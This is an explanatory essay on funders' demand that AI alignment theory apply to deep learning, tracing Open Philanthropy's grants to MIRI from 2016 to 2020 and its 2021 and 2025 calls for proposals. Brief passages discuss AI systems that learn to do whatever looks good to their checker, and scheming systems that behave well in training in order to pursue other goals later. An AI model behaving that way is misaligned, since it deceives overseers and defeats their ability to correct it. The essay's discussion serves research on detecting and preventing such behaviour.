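# The assumption that advanced AI will be scaled-up deep learning, and funders' demand that alignment theory apply to it

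## What is the premise, and what do funders ask for because of it?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some alignment researchers work on theory. They define terms, build mathematical models and prove theorems about how very capable systems would reason and behave, often before anyone knows how to build such systems. Many funders of this work ask applicants to show that their theory applies to deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. They ask for this because they expect that the first AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution will come from scaling up methods like those in use now.

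### Deep learning and transformative AI

A deep learning system is a neural network, a very large collection of simple calculating units ("neurons") in layers, each layer passing numbers on to the next. Every connection between neurons has a strength, its weight. Nobody writes down the rules that the network follows. Engineers show it examples, measure how wrong its output is, and adjust the weights so that the error shrinks a little. The usual way to do this is gradient descent. For each weight, a computer works out the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

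new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

After enough steps on enough data, the network can recognise faces or write software. In reinforcement learning, engineers use much the same procedure to raise a reward instead of lowering an error.

Most leading general-purpose models now share one architecture, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. A transformer's "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of an input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning. Nearly all current large language models are transformers trained on a vast amount of text. "Scaling up" used to mean using a bigger network, more data and more computing power in the first round of training. Since January 2025, more of the gains have come from further training after that round and from letting the model do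 more computation before it answers.

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The essay also gives a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in several ways. For example, it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that itself transforms the world. This bar is lower than the one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match a person at any intellectual task. A system that only sped up science might be transformative while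 lacking many human abilities.

Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects and doesn't specify how it is built, so someone who expects it within five years needs a separate argument that it will be deep learning.

### Theory about neural networks, and theory about any reasoner

Alignment theory is conceptual or mathematical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some of it starts from neural networks. A network with billions of weights can usually fit its training data in many ways that give different results on new cases. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these solutions rather than others that fit equally well. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this bias implicit in deep learning because nobody designed the algorithm to have it. Researchers try to identify the bias, for instance as a preference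 for smooth functions or for solutions whose weights are small overall, and then ask whether it amounts to a preference for simplicity.

One way to look for such a preference is to study a network before any training. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) discusses work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who gave random weights to a network that computes Boolean functions (true-or-false inputs, true-or-false output) and studied which functions resulted. The network tended to compute functions with short descriptions, under different ways of choosing the random weights. This is evidence about where a simple network starts. Predicting from it what a language model will do after months of training requires much more theory, which is the sort of work a funder might pay for.

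The question matters for alignment because the simple solution may be the wrong one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that even if developers wrote thousands of pages describing how an AI system should behave, and those pages singled out one fully aligned pattern of behaviour, training could still settle on a simpler and more dangerous reading of the same data. For example, the system might learn to do whatever looks good to the person checking it.

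Other alignment theory doesn't mention networks. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by exactly two. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by less than a certain fixed number. That should make a person more confident of the conjecture, but ordinary probability theory lacks the tools to determine how much more, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains. If statement A logically implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A: P(A) ≤ P(B). Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms and obeys this rule must also be certain of every theorem, including those nobody has proved yet.

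*Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, presents an algorithm that makes reasonable guesses about whether mathematical statements are true. The algorithm sets prices in an imaginary market, where each statement has a contract that pays one dollar if the statement is true. A price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70 per cent. Very roughly, the prices are good if no trader who uses an efficient strategy and can bear only limited losses can make unlimited profits. If the algorithm kept pricing some easily recognisable family of true statements at 50 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them all. An algorithm that passes the test must therefore eventually raise those prices, often long before it could check the statements one by one. The test and this argument apply to any reasoner, however it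 is built.

Researchers classify such work as agent foundations, meaning theory about reasoning, decision-making and goals in idealised agents, independent of how anyone builds them. MIRI's main programme in this area in the 2010s was called "highly reliable agent design" (HRAD). In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), independent researcher Alex Altair wants a mathematical account of what an agent is, from which people could work out how agents may act and how to build them safely. Altair hopes this account will do for agents what Newton's *Principia* did for moving bodies. Altair also argues that theory should be done early because people may get only one chance to build a powerful AI system that is safe.

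The two sorts of theory are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Altair keeps possible use in machine learning as a "guiding constraint", and wants to be able to examine a trained system and tell whether it contains an agent. But the agenda doesn't involve training networks or, for now, proving anything about transformers. Grantmakers could therefore disagree about whether it is linked to deep learning.

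### Three versions of the premise

"The first transformative AI will be scaled-up deep learning" is the premise, and people who say they accept it may be accepting different things.

The boldest version of the premise, the language-model version, is that transformative AI will be a large language model much like today's, with more training and better tools. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) comes closest to this version because it emphasizes agents built from language models.

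The neural-network version assumes only that transformative AI will be a large neural network trained by gradient descent, whatever its architecture and whatever it learns from. Open Philanthropy used this version in an earlier call, from 2021, which it described as "focused on scenarios where advanced AI systems are built out of large neural networks". Focusing on a scenario is a weaker commitment than predicting it, since a funder might choose the scenario because it is likely or because researchers can make progress on it now.

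One version of the premise is that developers will reach transformative AI without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. In a 2016 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the term "prosaic AGI" for AI built this way.

Some versions of the premise could turn out true while others turn out false. Suppose that in a few years a laboratory gives up the transformer. Its engineers try thousands of variations and find an architecture that uses a running memory instead of attention. They train a huge network with this design on video and on records of robots at work, and companies put it in charge of factories and research laboratories. Nobody has learned anything deep about intelligence; the new design just performs better with the same computing power. The no-new-ideas and neural-network versions would then be true, but the language-model version would be false.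 A theorem about attention would no longer describe the most important AI system in the world, though a theory of which solutions gradient descent tends to find might.

The language-model version implies the other two, but advanced AI could be deep learning without being prosaic. For example, a large network might become transformative only because somebody discovered a new principle, perhaps one that explains how a mind can learn from a single experience without losing what it knew before.

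The phrase "much like" is also vague. Current models work through long intermediate steps before they answer, and people would disagree about whether this makes them very different from the chatbots of 2022. A forecast that uses the phrase is therefore hard to score. It is much easier to agree that both are large neural networks trained by gradient descent, so the neural-network version is the most natural reading of the premise when nobody has specified another.

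### Who the funders are and how firmly they ask

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it gave more than twice as much in 2025 as all the other funders in its table combined, though the table leaves out the UK AI Security Institute. The institute, a government body, leads *The Alignment Project*, a fund backed by several governments, companies and charities, which awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Smaller sources include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, the open platform Manifund and EA Funds' new Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects.

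The requirement is a funder's rule or preference that alignment theorists show their work applies to deep learning systems. Its importance depends on how firmly the funder holds to it. A grantmaker might, for example, score proposals out of ten and normally fund those that reach seven.

- As a tie-breaker, the requirement comes into play only between similar proposals. Two theorists both score seven, there is money for one, and it goes to the theorist who has shown a link to deep learning.
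- As a higher bar, it raises the mark for theory without a link. Such a proposal might need a nine, so excellent work gets through and merely good work does not.
- As a condition of eligibility, it settles the matter before any scoring. A proposal without a link fails even if it would have earned a ten.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to research areas that accompanied its call for proposals, has something close to each. Open Philanthropy prefers theory with ties to experiment, sets a "high bar" for research into the nature of agency, and makes "real-world validity" an eligibility criterion for theory about inductive biases.

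The more firmly a funder demands a link to deep learning, the more it risks if the premise is wrong. A funder that used the link only to break ties would have lost little, because the proposals it rejected were about as good as the ones it chose. But a funder that required the link may have rejected the only work that would have helped.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning from the forecast to the requirement goes like this:

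1. The first transformative AI will be scaled-up deep learning.
2. If so, alignment theory with no link to deep learning will not help to align it.
3. If so, alignment theory with such a link will help.
4. Funders should therefore require the link.

The version of the premise in step 1 has to match what the funder asks for. A funder who wants theory to apply specifically to language models needs the language-model version. A funder who would accept any theory about large networks can rely on the neural-network version, which is more likely to be true because it holds in more possible futures.

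Step 2 is a claim about theory, and a person can accept the forecast and still reject it. The algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements is an example. A neural network that does mathematics also has to act on guesses about statements it cannot prove, so a defender can say that the theory describes good guessing for the network as much as for anything else. A critic can reply that nobody knows how to find those guesses among the weights or how to train the network to improve them, and that engineers would have no way to use the theorem. Much of this disagreement is about what it takes for a theory to "help".

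A link to deep learning guarantees very little. Some well-known mathematics of deep learning describes idealised networks, such as infinitely wide ones, because these are easier to analyse. A theory can therefore be entirely about neural networks that nobody builds. Open Philanthropy's guide itself suggests projects on how real deep learning departs from such idealisations. Step 3 is plausible only as the claim that a link gives a theory a better chance of helping.

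Step 4 does not follow from the first three steps alone. It turns a judgement about which theories are useful into a rule for proposals. Applicants must show how their theory connects to deep learning before they do the research, even though finding that connection may be the purpose of the research. Step 4 also treats the premise as settled. If the premise is only probable, the case for the rule depends on how probable it is, how strictly the funder applies the rule, and whether anyone else would fund the theory that the rule excludes.

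## How did Open Philanthropy weigh other kinds of AI between 2016 and 2022?

Open Philanthropy faced this choice in 2016, when it considered a large grant to MIRI, which worked mainly on agent foundations. This is the best-documented case of a funder applying the premise, because Open Philanthropy published its reasons and many of the expert reviews it had commissioned, and MIRI replied in public.

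### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI then had a budget of about $2 million a year. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI submitted four papers and one unpublished result, all from the HRAD programme. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements. One of these was the market-based algorithm from *Logical Induction*, which MIRI had not yet written up.

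The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that rewrite themselves. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will rely on proofs too, so the old one has to establish that those proofs are reliable. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent logical system of the relevant kind can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't establish this for a successor that uses the same system. Fallenstein and Kumar avoided this problem by assuming a little more at each level. A program could then reason about a program that checks proofs about another such program, to whatever depth the starting assumption allowed.

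Four technical advisers assessed the work: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, particularly how it might make advanced AI safer. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

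Overall, they found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception, and its outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project.

The advisers also mostly doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making advanced AI safe. Open Philanthropy reported a "strong consensus" that the work was "especially unlikely to be useful" if transformative AI came "within the next 20 years through deep-learning methods".

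This verdict applies only if AI becomes transformative by a certain date and through deep learning. It doesn't cover deep learning that becomes transformative in 2045, or a new kind of system that does so in 2030. Open Philanthropy also published no probability for the scenario it does cover. The advisers had all but dismissed MIRI's programme if they thought that scenario nearly certain, but a one-in-five chance would have left most of the question open.

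Open Philanthropy turned down a plan to give MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. It explained that its assessment was uncertain, that few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and that traditional funders were less likely to pay for it than for most other safety research. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail, and valued having researchers who approached the problem in an unusual way. The published reasons do not include the chance that AI would not be deep learning, although that is the obvious counterpart to the advisers' verdict. The published account is a summary, so someone may well have raised it in discussion.

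Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure it felt would best signal its attitude to MIRI. The size of the grant therefore doesn't show how likely Open Philanthropy thought it was that MIRI's theory would be needed, and giving a third of the yearly sum did not mean that it saw a one-in-three chance.

An early form of the requirement appears in the list of reservations. Open Philanthropy's intuition was that safety research works best when "closely coupled with cutting-edge machine learning research", and it worried that MIRI had very little hands-on experience with machine learning. A link to machine learning would help MIRI earn a renewal two years later, but it wasn't required. MIRI could make a stronger case that its theory was relevant, get impressive results from a machine learning agenda it had announced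 that May, or do good in some other new way.

### What the advisers expected AI to look like

Open Philanthropy's question to each adviser introduced the premise into the individual reviews. It asked how a paper might turn out to matter to "the safety of future ML systems" (ML is machine learning). That wording mostly excludes theory about other kinds of systems, though some advisers brought up such systems anyway.

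In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one adviser wrote that Fallenstein and Kumar's work might matter if AI reasoned by proving theorems and turned out very different from what the field was heading towards. The adviser thought this improbable. They added that such AI would probably take much longer to arrive, which made the problem less urgent, and that the problem would probably have easier solutions. A review of the paper *Inductive Coherence* also mentions "radically different AI systems than the natural extrapolation of deep RL" (deep reinforcement learning).

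A different kind of AI would plausibly take longer, since somebody has to invent it before anyone can scale it up. That justifies postponing the theory only if theorists could finish it quickly once they saw the new systems coming. If MIRI's problems take decades to solve, somebody has to start on them long before then.

Another adviser came closer to weighing the possibilities against each other, arguing that most safety research is likely to be useful only if AI develops in a particular way. The adviser thought the assumptions behind Fallenstein and Kumar's paper were "moderately less plausible" than those behind some other safety work, but that the case for the paper's relevance was "significantly stronger" if they held. The adviser rated the paper "fairly typical" in promise. A funder could assess research on any unlikely path in the same way, by asking how likely the path is and how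 much the research would help if AI took it.

Much of the criticism in the reviews had nothing to do with neural networks. *Inductive Coherence* guarantees that a reasoner's probabilities will eventually become sensible. One adviser wanted to know instead whether a system that thinks for a while and then acts is behaving reasonably. An outside reviewer pointed out that the paper's algorithm runs in double-exponential time. If it took exactly 2^(2^n) steps, n = 5 would need about four billion steps and n = 6 about 18 billion billion. Someone sure that deep learning would fail might have rejected the paper on these grounds alone, so the low marks are poor evidence of how much weight the advisers gave to other kinds of AI.

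A critic complained in 2017 that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured safety work based on it, and so might share a blind spot. A defender answered that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach and later moved towards machine learning, and that few people outside MIRI knew its work better. According to Open Philanthropy, Christiano also tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI. His history counts against the idea that the advisers were simply unfamiliar with MIRI's theory, but they could still have shared an assumption about what AI would look like.

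### MIRI's reply: theory might change which AI comes first

Before the reviews came in, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20 per cent chance of a "good" rating from the advisers for its importance to AI risk, and a 45 per cent chance of a "bad" one. MIRI predicted that reviewers with limited time would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, their low opinion was weak evidence that it had made little progress. But an organisation doing poor work could make the same prediction and be right.

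Afterwards Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, accepted a good deal of what the advisers had said. He agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and explained that MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for writing down claims such as "this program outputs 7". He saw the algorithm's double-exponential running time as progress because no computer could run the older theories of ideal reasoning at all.

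Soares thought the real disagreement was about two other things. He thought that without a principled understanding of how smarter-than-human AI reasons, aligning it would be much harder than the advisers expected. He also thought, more than they did, that basic research could easily change which kind of transformative AI comes first. He had in mind a change as large as the move from expert systems, which follow rules people write, to deep learning.

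MIRI presented the same idea to its donors that autumn, asking them to imagine all possible smarter-than-human systems as a very wide space in which the designs that people could align are a small target. It meant most of its research to give the field ideas for new techniques that were in or near that target and more principled than the machine learning of the day. It also said it avoided problems that universities and companies were well placed to solve.

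A funder who assumes that advanced AI will be scaled-up deep learning looks for alignment theory that applies to it. MIRI hoped that theory would influence what people built, so a poor fit with deep learning was not in itself a reason to reject a theory. On this view, the chance of a non-prosaic path (a route to transformative AI that needs a qualitatively new idea or a different kind of system) depends partly on what funders pay for.

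But the plan required theorists to redirect a whole field, and MIRI had seven technical researchers. A funder could agree that better-understood AI would be safer and still doubt that such a small institute could bring it about. Soares acknowledged that people disagreed about this too. Ten years later, the leading systems are still large neural networks.

### Dewey's estimates

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave his own view of HRAD, with rough numbers. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had disputed some of the numbers, and he thought it very likely that parts of his assessment would prove wrong.

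He started from the best case for HRAD that he could construct. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, people will probably make many mistakes in designing one. Even a minor mistake could be catastrophic in a system so capable that nobody can intervene any more. People should therefore work out such an account first. Dewey compared this to basic science, such as Faraday's and Maxwell's, whose results would have been hard to predict. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he doubted that HRAD would yield one that engineers could use. His estimates were:

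- about 25 per cent that HRAD would be applicable to early advanced AI systems;
- about 20 per cent that mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI, if researchers did relatively little other alignment work;
- about 10 per cent that it would be very helpful once he took other alignment work into account, which was the figure he thought should guide decisions;
- about 75 per cent that other research, especially on AI that learns to reason from humans, was more promising.

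The 25 per cent was low because Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone explain or fix a fault in an AI system. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, resembles HRAD, and it did not seem to have been useful in real systems. Even a correct theory might take too many resources to approximate, or use the wrong concepts. For example, if a network predicts its next input, researchers might be able to describe it as an approximation of ideal prediction and still not understand how it works or why it fails.

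Dewey reached 20 per cent after also considering that few AI researchers supported HRAD. He took their lack of interest seriously because some of them had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to build systems that people can correct. As a counterexample, he said he was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward for philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had become advocates of it.

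The last cut, to 10 per cent, came from the rival approach, in which developers would train a system to reason in steps that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would then require a series of steps that people had endorsed. Dewey drew on Christiano, who argued that the system would not need a perfect model of human wishes, because with even a vague one it could infer that people don't want to be killed and that it should ask when it is unsure. One critic replied that Christiano's approach might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

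The 75 per cent is not a factor to multiply by the others. HRAD could be the less promising approach and still help.

Dewey never put a number on the possibility that matters most here. A "large portion" of his credence that HRAD would apply, he wrote, came from the chance that advanced AI would not look much like today's. His figures do imply a minimum for that chance:

P(HRAD applies) = P(AI is different) × P(HRAD applies if different) + P(AI is similar) × P(HRAD applies if similar) = 0.25

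If "large portion" means at least half, the first product is at least 0.125. HRAD's chance of applying to a different kind of AI can't be more than 1, so the chance that AI is different must be at least 12.5 per cent. If Dewey gave HRAD only an even chance of applying there, the minimum rises to 25 per cent. This inference rests on a vague phrase, and some future neural networks might count as not looking much like today's, but Dewey can hardly have thought a different kind of AI was a remote possibility.

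The cut from 20 to 10 per cent may also depend on the premise, though this too is inference. Dewey thought that learning from humans fitted well with the AI research of the time, and was broad enough that he would be very surprised if it did not apply to early advanced systems. If AI took an unexpected form, however, learning from humans might work less well and HRAD would have less competition. Dewey gave one figure for all cases, so his figure for a future without deep learning could have been much higher than 10 per cent.

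### Why Dewey still wanted some of this work

Ten per cent was enough for Dewey to want HRAD research to continue. Other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's support could make more difference there. MIRI could also use extra money without taking up much of Open Philanthropy's staff time, unlike most other safety research. He also wanted enough HRAD research to continue for people to find out if it was more important than it looked. But he thought other safety research was much better at bringing new people into the field. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

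One reader suspected that Dewey would have said the same if MIRI had been half or twice its size. This reader would have wanted everyone available to work on a topic with a 10 per cent chance of being decisive.

If advanced AI resembles today's, researchers can test HRAD's theory on existing systems and see whether it explains anything. But Dewey also wrote that he did not know how to get much evidence about HRAD's applicability if advanced AI turned out to be different, and much of his hope for HRAD rested on that possibility. Years of failure to explain neural networks would give him little evidence about that case, so a funder who wants to prepare for it has to pay without expecting to learn early whether HRAD works.

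Soares answered Dewey in the same discussion, using the programming language C to illustrate the danger of small early mistakes. In the early 1970s, C's designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice still causes security flaws. He argued that a mistake in the basic design of an AI system could similarly make it extremely hard to align.

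Soares cited Bayes and Claude Shannon as examples of how theory helps in practice. Bayes's theorem is a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and Shannon founded information theory. Neither man fully described an AI system, but basic theory like theirs helps people choose the right tools for a problem and judge whether they are getting closer to a solution. Machine learning researchers also use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods. Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way. He thought AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas that the field was already using.

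That would be a reason to fund such theory even if the premise is true. But Soares's examples are famous successes, so they show that basic theory can guide practice but not how often it does. Dewey was asking how likely this particular theory was to guide practice.

### Larger grants, with the same doubts

Open Philanthropy had planned to reassess MIRI in depth after two years, but it acted sooner and in October 2017 awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) described this as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. At $1.25 million a year, the grant was close to the yearly sum that Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016, and it covered a longer period. Gregory Lewis, who had criticised MIRI's output after its 2016 appeal to donors, lost a $1,000 bet, made at even odds, that the next review would not be more favourable.

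Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. One was a very positive review of logical induction by an outside machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded in the field as outstanding. The other was that it had since made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. But it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", taking into account "how different it is from other research on AI safety".

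In that last phrase, Open Philanthropy comes closer than anywhere else in these grant decisions to giving research credit for being useful if advanced AI is not scaled-up deep learning. Theory unlike everyone else's is more likely to help if everyone else is wrong, but they could be wrong about deep learning or only about how to align it. Open Philanthropy did not say which it had in mind, or that it had become less confident that advanced AI would be scaled-up deep learning. The new evidence was about the quality of MIRI's mathematics, and it came from an expert in machine learning.

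In 2017, Open Philanthropy funded MIRI's theoretical work even though it had no clear link to deep learning and Open Philanthropy's advisers remained doubtful, so such a link cannot have been a condition of eligibility. Open Philanthropy held MIRI to a higher standard, but one excellent review was enough to meet it.

Two more grants followed. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) lists a February 2019 grant of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. The 2020 grant was $7,703,750, also over two years. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support, a separate body, recommended both grants, and its members' combined judgements set the amounts. In both 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic pros and cons was much the same as before.

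MIRI (2020) calculated that the new grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, about 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's funding.

Open Philanthropy continued to fund MIRI, an institute known for theory of this kind, and gave it larger grants than before, without publishing any new argument that the theory would apply to deep learning. The larger sums don't establish that its belief in non-prosaic AI grew. Grants set by combined judgement can grow because some members like the research, because others value MIRI's influence on the field, or because the organisation plans to expand. The money was also general support, which MIRI could spend on any of its work.

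### The 2021 call for work on deep learning

The call for proposals that Open Philanthropy issued in 2021 was much stricter. Open Philanthropy asked for "projects working with deep learning systems" and offered up to $1 million over up to two years. Each proposal had to fit one of four research directions:

- measuring and forecasting the risks from AI systems as they improve;
- finding ways for people to give AI systems useful feedback on tasks that are hard to judge;
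- interpretability, which means working out what goes on inside a neural network;
- making AI systems truthful and honest.

The direction on feedback has much in common with the research on learning from humans that Dewey had preferred to HRAD. Nick Beckstead, the main investigator for the 2016 grant to MIRI, wrote the explanation of the risks with Asya Bergal. They warned that their views might not represent Open Philanthropy as a whole.

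Proposals to this call had to be linked to deep learning, so a theorem about ideal reasoners did not qualify, however good it was. Some parts of the call did accept conceptual work. Under truthful and honest AI, for instance, applicants could propose new definitions and concepts if these were "fruitful for relevant ML research". A philosopher with a theory of honesty could have applied by showing how it would help researchers train or test a language model.

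This focus does not show how likely Open Philanthropy thought other kinds of AI were. At the time, it was still supporting MIRI through a two-year grant made in 2020. A funder can restrict one programme to the future it considers most likely and fund work on other possibilities elsewhere. The call did not mention any such division, so we can only infer whether Open Philanthropy intended one.

The grants followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy first reported a total of about $14.5 million. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of the money Open Philanthropy directs, updated the figure to $16,604,737 in May 2025 in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). Of the 24 recipients it names, eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risks and one on something else. Nearly all the recipients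 were at universities.

MIRI's four general support grants between 2016 and 2020 add up to $14.6 million, so the two totals are close. But they don't show that Open Philanthropy funded two kinds of AI equally, because MIRI was free to spend its grants on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy made other AI safety grants that neither total includes. Anyone with a suitable project on neural networks could also answer the call, whereas a theorist outside MIRI could not apply for any of the $14.6 million.

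## What do funders ask of alignment theory in 2025 and 2026?

In its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy funded only work on deep learning systems. Its larger 2025 call included some areas specifically for theory. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and listed 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and warned applicants that proposals in three would face a high bar. Both groups included areas open to theorists.

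### Language models, or something that carries over to them

Open Philanthropy's call begins by forecasting that developers would release the most capable AI system in history in 2025, perhaps several times, without needing "any spectacular breakthroughs." This forecast resembles the assumption that advanced AI will be scaled-up deep learning but covers only that year. Open Philanthropy added that no one knew how long the trend would last, and that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. It wanted to prepare for "the chance" that AI systems could automate most knowledge work in just a few years, which it could do without thinking this likely.

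According to the FAQ, a project should either study large language models or have insights "plausibly transferable" to them. This requirement applies to all 21 areas and is narrower than the 2021 rule. It fits the language-model version of the premise.

The word "plausibly" leaves much to the evaluators' judgment, though. A proof about gradient descent in any large network should pass easily. A theorist who proves that a certain kind of ideal reasoner keeps its goals when it rewrites itself has to persuade an evaluator that the result is relevant to language models, starting with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured areas it already knew and was not a list of the objectively most important ones.

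### What theory has to show

Open Philanthropy wanted theory even if AI continues to be built much as it is now, because many current safety techniques work only while an AI system can't completely outsmart the people overseeing it. For systems far beyond human level, Open Philanthropy wanted a more principled way to predict behaviour. It compared this to nuclear power plants and rockets, which people trust because of well-tested theories and not just trial and error.

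But Open Philanthropy (2025) wrote in its guide to the research areas that experiments are usually a more sensible way than theory to answer questions about today's language models. Theory is useful when experiments can't answer a question, for example one about every possible input.

Open Philanthropy made "real-world validity" a condition of eligibility for work on inductive biases. Theorists were expected to avoid relying heavily on assumptions that fail in realistic settings, and to check that real neural networks don't commonly violate their claims. The research also had to be of a kind that could feasibly apply to powerful systems like language models. Open Philanthropy preferred regular experiments, first in toy models and then in real language models as early as possible.

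One of the suggested projects concerns the "speed prior", a preference for computations that finish quickly, which some researchers have discussed. A scheming system, one that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, has to work out that behaving well serves those goals. An honest system can skip that step, so training that favours quick computations might favour honest systems. But a transformer passes every piece of text through the same number of layers, however hard the task, so an extra step inside those layers may take no extra time. Open Philanthropy invited theorists to find out whether the idea has a counterpart in more realistic descriptions of training, so a proof about an abstract ranking of computer programs would not meet the condition.

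The one starred theoretical area is even closer to real networks. The task, which Open Philanthropy took from work by Wu and Hilton, is to estimate the probability of misbehaviour that is too rare to measure by random sampling. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a billion runs. A million tests have about a one in a thousand chance of catching it, but if people run the model a billion times a day, they should expect it about once a day.

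One way is to choose inputs that make the behaviour more likely and then correct for having chosen them, which statisticians call importance sampling. Open Philanthropy was more interested in "activation extrapolation", in which researchers record numbers inside the network on ordinary inputs, fit a probability distribution to them, and calculate how much of the distribution lies in the dangerous region. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever some internal score passes 60, and 10,000 ordinary runs give scores in a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 5. A score of 60 is six standard deviations above the average, so the researchers would estimate the chance of misbehaviour at about one in a billion, even though no run came near 60.

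However, if extreme scores are more common than the bell curve implies, the true probability could be thousands of times higher than the estimate. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred projects to start with behaviour common enough that estimates can be checked by brute-force sampling. This mathematical work suits people with strong theoretical backgrounds, and it is necessarily tied to deep learning because it requires looking inside a trained network.

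### The high bar for agency and new approaches

Foundational research on agency was also eligible. Open Philanthropy wrote that it "may" be interested in how to identify agents, which superintelligent minds would keep their goals and reasoning stable when they reflect on themselves, and whether an AI system represents its goals separately from its beliefs. Much of this research is also called agent foundations. Applicants needed a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult subjects, and had to have engaged deeply with earlier work or be willing to. For this research, Open Philanthropy preferred ties to experiments but didn't require them. Researchers could, for instance, test a method for identifying agents in a simulated world where something like agency emerges. Open Philanthropy wanted such ties because progress on agency had been extremely difficult and disconnected from real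 AI systems, though it acknowledged that this was partly because the research concerns powerful systems that don't exist yet.

Open Philanthropy gave different reasons for the high bar. It said that the topic had attracted interest "out of proportion to its tractability" and that its own staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.

It gave much the same warning about "moonshots", entirely new agendas for aligning superintelligence, citing a lack of clear progress, especially towards methods that could compete with language models in their use of computing power. It also marked designs for more transparent language models with a dagger, and required applicants in that area to plan to build at least a small working model.

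These reasons are mostly about evaluation. A funder might worry that it can't recognise good theory about AI that depends on a qualitatively new idea, or tell whether the theorists are making progress. It could have these worries whether it thought transformative AI was as likely as not to need such an idea or was nearly certain that scaled-up deep learning would be enough. The high bar therefore doesn't show how likely Open Philanthropy thought other paths were. In 2016 its advisers tied their doubts about MIRI to a scenario in which deep learning leads to advanced AI within 20 years, but the 2025 guide doesn't tie its doubts about agency research to any such scenario.

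The complaint that theory is too far from real systems, which underlies the preference for experiments, comes closest to relying on the premise that advanced AI will be scaled-up deep learning. That distance matters most if the systems that need aligning will resemble today's, but it matters even if they won't, because theorists with nothing to test can go wrong for years without noticing. The preference for efficient moonshots also makes language models the standard to beat, though Open Philanthropy said it was interested in more expensive ideas that offered a new perspective on the central risks.

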